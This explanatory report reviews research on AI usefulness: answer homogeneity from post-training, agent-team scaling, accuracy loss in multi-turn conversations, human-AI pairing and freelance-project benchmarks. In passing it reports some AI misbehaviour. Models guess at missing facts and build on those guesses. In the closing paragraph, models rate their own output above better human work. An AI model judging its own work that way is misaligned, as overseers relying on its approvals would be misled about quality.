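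*Artificial Hivemind* also has no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might favor that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most came from language models, so they did not use the answers. The small human sample in *NoveltyBench* supports the view that people's answers vary more than models' do, but it cannot show how much more across a whole population.

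Newer models show little sign of having solved the problem. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average similarity of 0.805 on requests for metaphors, in line with the earlier results. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. When the options differed only in their labels, most models favored option C. When one item was labeled "Recommended", every model overwhelmingly chose it.

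### Why models converge

Post-training can narrow a model's answers even when people would be equally happy with several. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this narrowing to the people who rate answers. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model considered its wording more probable. The researchers call this preference for familiar text typicality bias, and they describe it with a simple formula:

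reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

If α is positive, familiar answers earn extra reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, of weight β, the best policy gives each of several equally good answers a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%, so the bias turns a mild preference for the first joke into a strong one.

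The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so these ratings were clearly biased. Some of the bias may be reasonable, because familiar wording can be easier to read and correctness is only one part of helpfulness. The formula also leaves out other causes.

Repeated training examples are one reason a model's answers can be alike. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The paper also cites a study of the stages of post-training, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while training on people's preferences reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to a question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

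Reward models can make matters worse by scoring one answer above another that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched these ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. A model trained on such scores could learn to prefer one of several equally good answers. Models may also resemble each other because companies train them on similar or synthetic text, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

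### Getting more variety

Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical one, while a request for a set with probabilities may bring out the range that the base model learned. Zhang and colleagues found that this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as it was with direct requests, raised human ratings by 25.7% and restored about two-thirds of the base model's variety. The gains were larger for more capable models.

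Most of the method's benefit may come from asking for several answers at once rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared the method with a plain request for a list. With GPT-4o and up to 50 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities changed the coverage of possible answers from 68.1% to 68.6% in one version of the prompt and from 89.8% to 84.3% in another.

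Stated probabilities could still help in tasks that need a particular spread of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a model may state the right probabilities and still fail to follow them. One of its example prompts tells a model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and asks it to match the target distribution instead. If a model can state the probabilities correctly, ordinary software can make the random choice.

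In *NoveltyBench*, asking a model for unique answers or rewording the request had only a small effect on how varied its answers were. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one brought three leading models up to roughly the same variety as human answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues got better results by changing only the wording of the prompt, though the gain depended on the measure. Asking models to write as a poet known for surprising images made answers from the same model 66% more varied by one measure. The most common idea also fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the added variety may have been in how the answers were worded.

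A company can add such instructions itself, so users need not know about them. The main advantage of training for variety is that it can change a model's default behavior. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that further training can correct both too little variety and too much. *PRISM* warns that supplying several solutions to each training problem is not enough if the model still learns to favor one, so the reward must also preserve the differences between them.

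### Effects across many users

AI help can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than stories written without AI help, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to use the ideas, so writers making their own choices would not correct the loss of variety.

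In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with a post-trained model produced less varied work as a group, but people who used the base version of GPT-3 did not. This fits the evidence that much of the loss of variety happens in post-training.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment that found the opposite effect on variety. More than 800 people saw examples of creative ideas, some from ChatGPT and others from earlier participants, before giving their own. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied over time but did not make individual ideas more creative. The results may differ because the AI ideas joined a shared pool of human ones instead of guiding each person's work separately.

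Later findings are also mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that groups produce more similar ideas when they brainstorm with models, but also that originality depends more on the prompt than on the choice of model, and that the gap between people and models varies by task. Wide use of AI therefore risks making ideas more alike, but that depends on how people use the models.

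### Teams of agents

Developers can also have several copies of a model work together on one task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when this helps. An agent here is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a web browser. The team compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their results without comparing them.
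- In a centralized team, one agent assigns work to the others and checks it.
- In a decentralized team, agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the other agents talk among themselves.

The researchers gave each team the same total step limit as a single agent. The table shows how much the success rate changed relative to a single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

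| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was almost zero. Teams did well at financial analysis because different agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item, while a team used much of its budget dividing up this short job and exchanging messages. Teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

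Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the best team beat a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and teams gained little in command-line computing, where it succeeded 34% of the time. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems to matter more. The statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the cases held back from fitting, but it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates.

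Checking also mattered. Independent teams had the lowest average success rate, 37%, compared with 46.6% for single agents. The paper reports that errors in these teams grew 17-fold, but that figure measures extra work recorded in each run. The share of failed tasks rose far less, by roughly 10% to 30% across the team designs.

The poor result for independent teams is consistent with *Large Language Monkeys*, which counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The independent teams had no way to choose the best result and had to share a fixed budget. The team experiments also used at most four agents, so they provide little evidence about large teams.

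*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested bigger teams on building web applications. Tokens used per agent fell until a team had about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. These figures show that coordination takes more tokens as a team grows, but they don't measure the quality of the finished software. A developer with money for sixteen agents might do better with two teams of eight, provided the work divides cleanly or something can check which team's result is better.

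## Usefulness over a whole conversation or job

In the tests of repeated attempts and teams, a model receives a complete request at the start. People who use a chatbot often leave something out, notice the gap when they see the reply, and then correct themselves or ask for something else. Paid work can also take hundreds of steps that depend on one another. Scores on isolated prompts don't measure these interactions, so they can miss help that builds up over many replies or steps.

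### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. They split 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, including Python functions, database queries and school mathematics, into short pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

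The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay's net gain is only 12 an hour. A model that answers before it receives the information about melting will get three hours. That wrong answer then becomes part of the model's input for every later reply.

The team tested 15 models, with ten runs per task in each format. Scores were 39% lower on average when the user sent the task in pieces over several messages. When the user sent all the pieces as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their usual score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring was also more lenient for conversations, because a model could answer after every message and succeeded if any answer was right.

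Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each task, Laban and colleagues compared a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs with its 10th-percentile score. In conversation, the 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, but the gap between the two scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. Like a model with high coverage, the models could often do the task on some attempts, but a user normally has only one conversation.

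The models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and build on those guesses. Reasoning models did no better; their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Even with the randomness removed from word choice, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% for a complete request.

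The simulated user kept supplying facts without objecting to the model's mistakes. A real user might object and get a better result. But real users also forget facts and change their minds, which the simulation excluded, and Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the problem.

### Newer models

The same team later retested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models dropped only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

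*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only some newer models lost fewer points in conversation than GPT-4o. On a similar set of tasks, GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. Two other newer models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, lost 21.1 and 22.4. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but lost more points than Luna.

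To test whether a model's own earlier replies caused its failures, Li and colleagues replaced all of them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite its final answer. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong. Some of these answers would also have changed if the model had just tried again. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required commands to other software and fell by 13 points on programming, perhaps because a program often builds on an earlier draft. Removing a model's earlier replies is therefore a poor general remedy.

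Losses were smaller when models could look up documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. The average loss was 11.7% when the search used all of the user's messages so far. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model, lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B ranked fifth on complete questions but lost only 0.7 points. Llama-3.3-70B started 5.1 points ahead of Gemma and ended about level with it.

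*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar decline with real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that uses the same task in both formats.

### Requests that change

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models on conversations in which users change what they want. A user might look for a restaurant in New York, correct that to Brooklyn, and then ask the model to book a table. The researchers built each conversation backwards from an existing test question, which became the user's last request, so the original checker could score the final answer.

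The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right.

| Conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Research questions | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| User reveals details in two later messages | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| User makes two corrections | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| User switches task twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

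The mathematics column uses 200 questions and the others only 50 or 100, so small differences in the other columns may be due to chance. In mathematics, gradual disclosure now lowers GPT-5.5's accuracy very little, but switching tasks still causes many errors. The length of the conversation did not cause these errors. With GPT-5.1, adding three messages that changed nothing left mathematics accuracy at about 87%, while adding three more changes lowered it to 82%.

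Some of the other results depend on the test conditions. GPT-5.1 scored zero on software repair when the request changed, and it often reached the limit of 100 tool calls per message. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on the same tasks.

### Training for the rest of the conversation

Opinions differ on whether better models will solve this problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaling cannot solve it, because a larger model only gets better at guessing what an average user would mean by a vague request. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.2 scored above 90% on complete requests but 48.5% when the same tasks arrived in pieces.

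The argument is sound for the early messages, because a model has no access to preferences the user has not expressed. It is less convincing for the final answer, because by then the user has supplied every fact. The models in the 2025 study did nearly as well as usual when they received the same facts all at once. Liu and colleagues themselves raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% by having a model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, with no further facts from the user. Much of the failure therefore comes from how models use information they already have, and training can improve that.

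A small experiment by Tack and colleagues supports this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on conversations in which the request changed, and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. After fewer than 50 training steps, its accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on such conversations and did not fall on complete requests. By contrast, letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer made almost no difference.

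Wu and colleagues went further in *CollabLLM* (2025) by rewarding each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. The training software takes a possible reply, simulates several ways the conversation could continue, and scores each whole conversation by how well it serves the user's goal. The reward for the reply is the expected score, which the software estimates by averaging:

reward for a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation, given the goal)

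Here R is the scoring function for a whole conversation. Suppose a user opens with Jay's question and gives no numbers. One reply guesses three hours, and another asks how many snowballs Jay needs and how quickly he makes them. The software simulates three continuations of each reply and rewards the reply by the fraction that end with the right answer, which is one of three (0.33) for the guess and two of three (0.67) for the clarifying question. Training then makes the clarifying question more likely, although a grader who saw only the two replies might prefer the one that contained an answer.

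This method addresses the problem directly, but the quality of the reward is limited by the quality of the simulated users and the scoring function. If R doesn't account for the user's time, the model may learn to ask too many questions. Each reward also requires several simulated conversations, which makes training more expensive. A laboratory that adopted the method would still be scaling reinforcement learning, but with a different reward.

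### People and AI together

The usefulness of a conversation also depends on what the person does with the answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

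That comparison is demanding because a pair can fall short even when the AI helps the person. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI system 85% and the two together 80%, the doctor has improved but the pair still does worse than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI brought gains when the people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. Stronger models could therefore make losses more common, unless people also learn when to rely on them.

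*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments and add them to a similar analysis automatically. In October 2026 it put the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.52. This suggests that newer research has not overturned the earlier result, but the two intervals overlap too much for it to be good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

*UpBench* (2025) describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's 2025 proposal for centaur evaluations, which are benchmarks that test a person and an AI system together. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, but its mistakes are so convincing that the user catches none of them. Another gets 85 right but flags its uncertain answers clearly enough for the user to correct ten of its 15 mistakes. The first model scores higher when tested alone, but the user ends up with 95 right answers with the second model and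 only 90 with the first.

There is also an economic case for such tests. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argued that AI creates more value when it lets people do new things than when it imitates them, and that workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them. Developers and executives nevertheless have too much incentive to automate. A benchmark that ranks models working alone adds to that incentive.

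Paired tests are slower and more expensive, and their results depend on who takes part and how much practice they have had. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) says these difficulties can be overcome. The harder objection, from the meta-analyses, is that if a model does better without a person, a paired score may mostly measure how much the person worsens the result. The score would still be useful wherever a doctor or an engineer must approve the result.

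### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tests how well AI agents do a complete job alone. Its projects come from real freelance work in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

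| Date | Best agent's model | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rise reflects both better models and the stronger agent scaffolding used in the July tests. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score.

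Modest gains in reliability can produce a rise this steep, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task. If a project takes 100 independent steps that must all go right, an agent that completes 2.5% of such projects has an error rate of 3.6% per step, while one that completes 41.3% has an error rate of 0.9%. Cutting the error rate per step to a quarter could therefore make an agent complete 16 times as many projects. This calculation is only an illustration, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes.

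The index leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on it rise. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could replace a whole profession. The agent receives a full brief and delivers one result, whereas a freelancer may also have to find out what the client wants and revise the work.

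### Epoch AI's own work

An organization can avoid some of these limits by testing models on work it understands well. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed testing AI on tasks that people do regularly and repeating the tests as models improve. It described a trial in which agents attempted parts of its writer's own job.

In a larger test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

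The models' mistakes on research tasks were often failures to keep working on a problem. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A good researcher looks for what is wrong with the first result, revises it, and may change the question. A test that scores only the first answer cannot measure this skill, and training that rewards single answers gives a model little practice in it.

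GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. One organization's tasks and standards may not be typical, and graders who know the work well can be strict, but 17 points is still a large difference between two models that are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

### More code, few more releases

Even excellent work on one part of a job may add little to the final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined records of each developer's AI use and work to compare developers who had adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not.

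Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. With interactive coding agents added, the total increase was 140%, and with autonomous agents it was 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but downloads did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the parts of the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. If both matter equally, the standard economic formula for this elasticity is

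output = [½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where A is the AI contribution and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by just 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity, but the result is close to the measured rise in releases.

The flat downloads are harder to interpret. People have limited time for new apps, so downloads might not rise even if the apps were better. Some of the extra code may also improve existing products, which would not show up in a count of new apps. The slow growth in releases is clearer evidence that writing code was only one of the constraints.

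### Whether the gap is closing

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that scaling and better training will make models useful for whole jobs. Scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, a gain too large to dismiss, while laboratories still relied heavily on tests of single results. The retests of conversations also show progress, but it is slower and less even. On the evidence so far, models have improved faster at long jobs with a complete brief than at working out what a person wants.

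Single-answer scores have therefore been a fair guide to progress over time, since newer models tend to do better on both benchmarks and real projects. They are much less reliable for choosing between models released around the same time. Grok 4.5 beat GPT-5.6 Luna on complete requests, but its performance dropped more in conversation. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on benchmarks but fell well behind on Epoch AI's work. Laboratories face a similar choice when they compare two training recipes, and a benchmark could lead them to keep the less useful one.

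AI might also take over the human review and testing that now slow down software releases. To do that, models would need to be able to judge finished work, including their own. Epoch AI found that the models it tested preferred their own output to better work by people, so letting them approve their own code would be risky for now.
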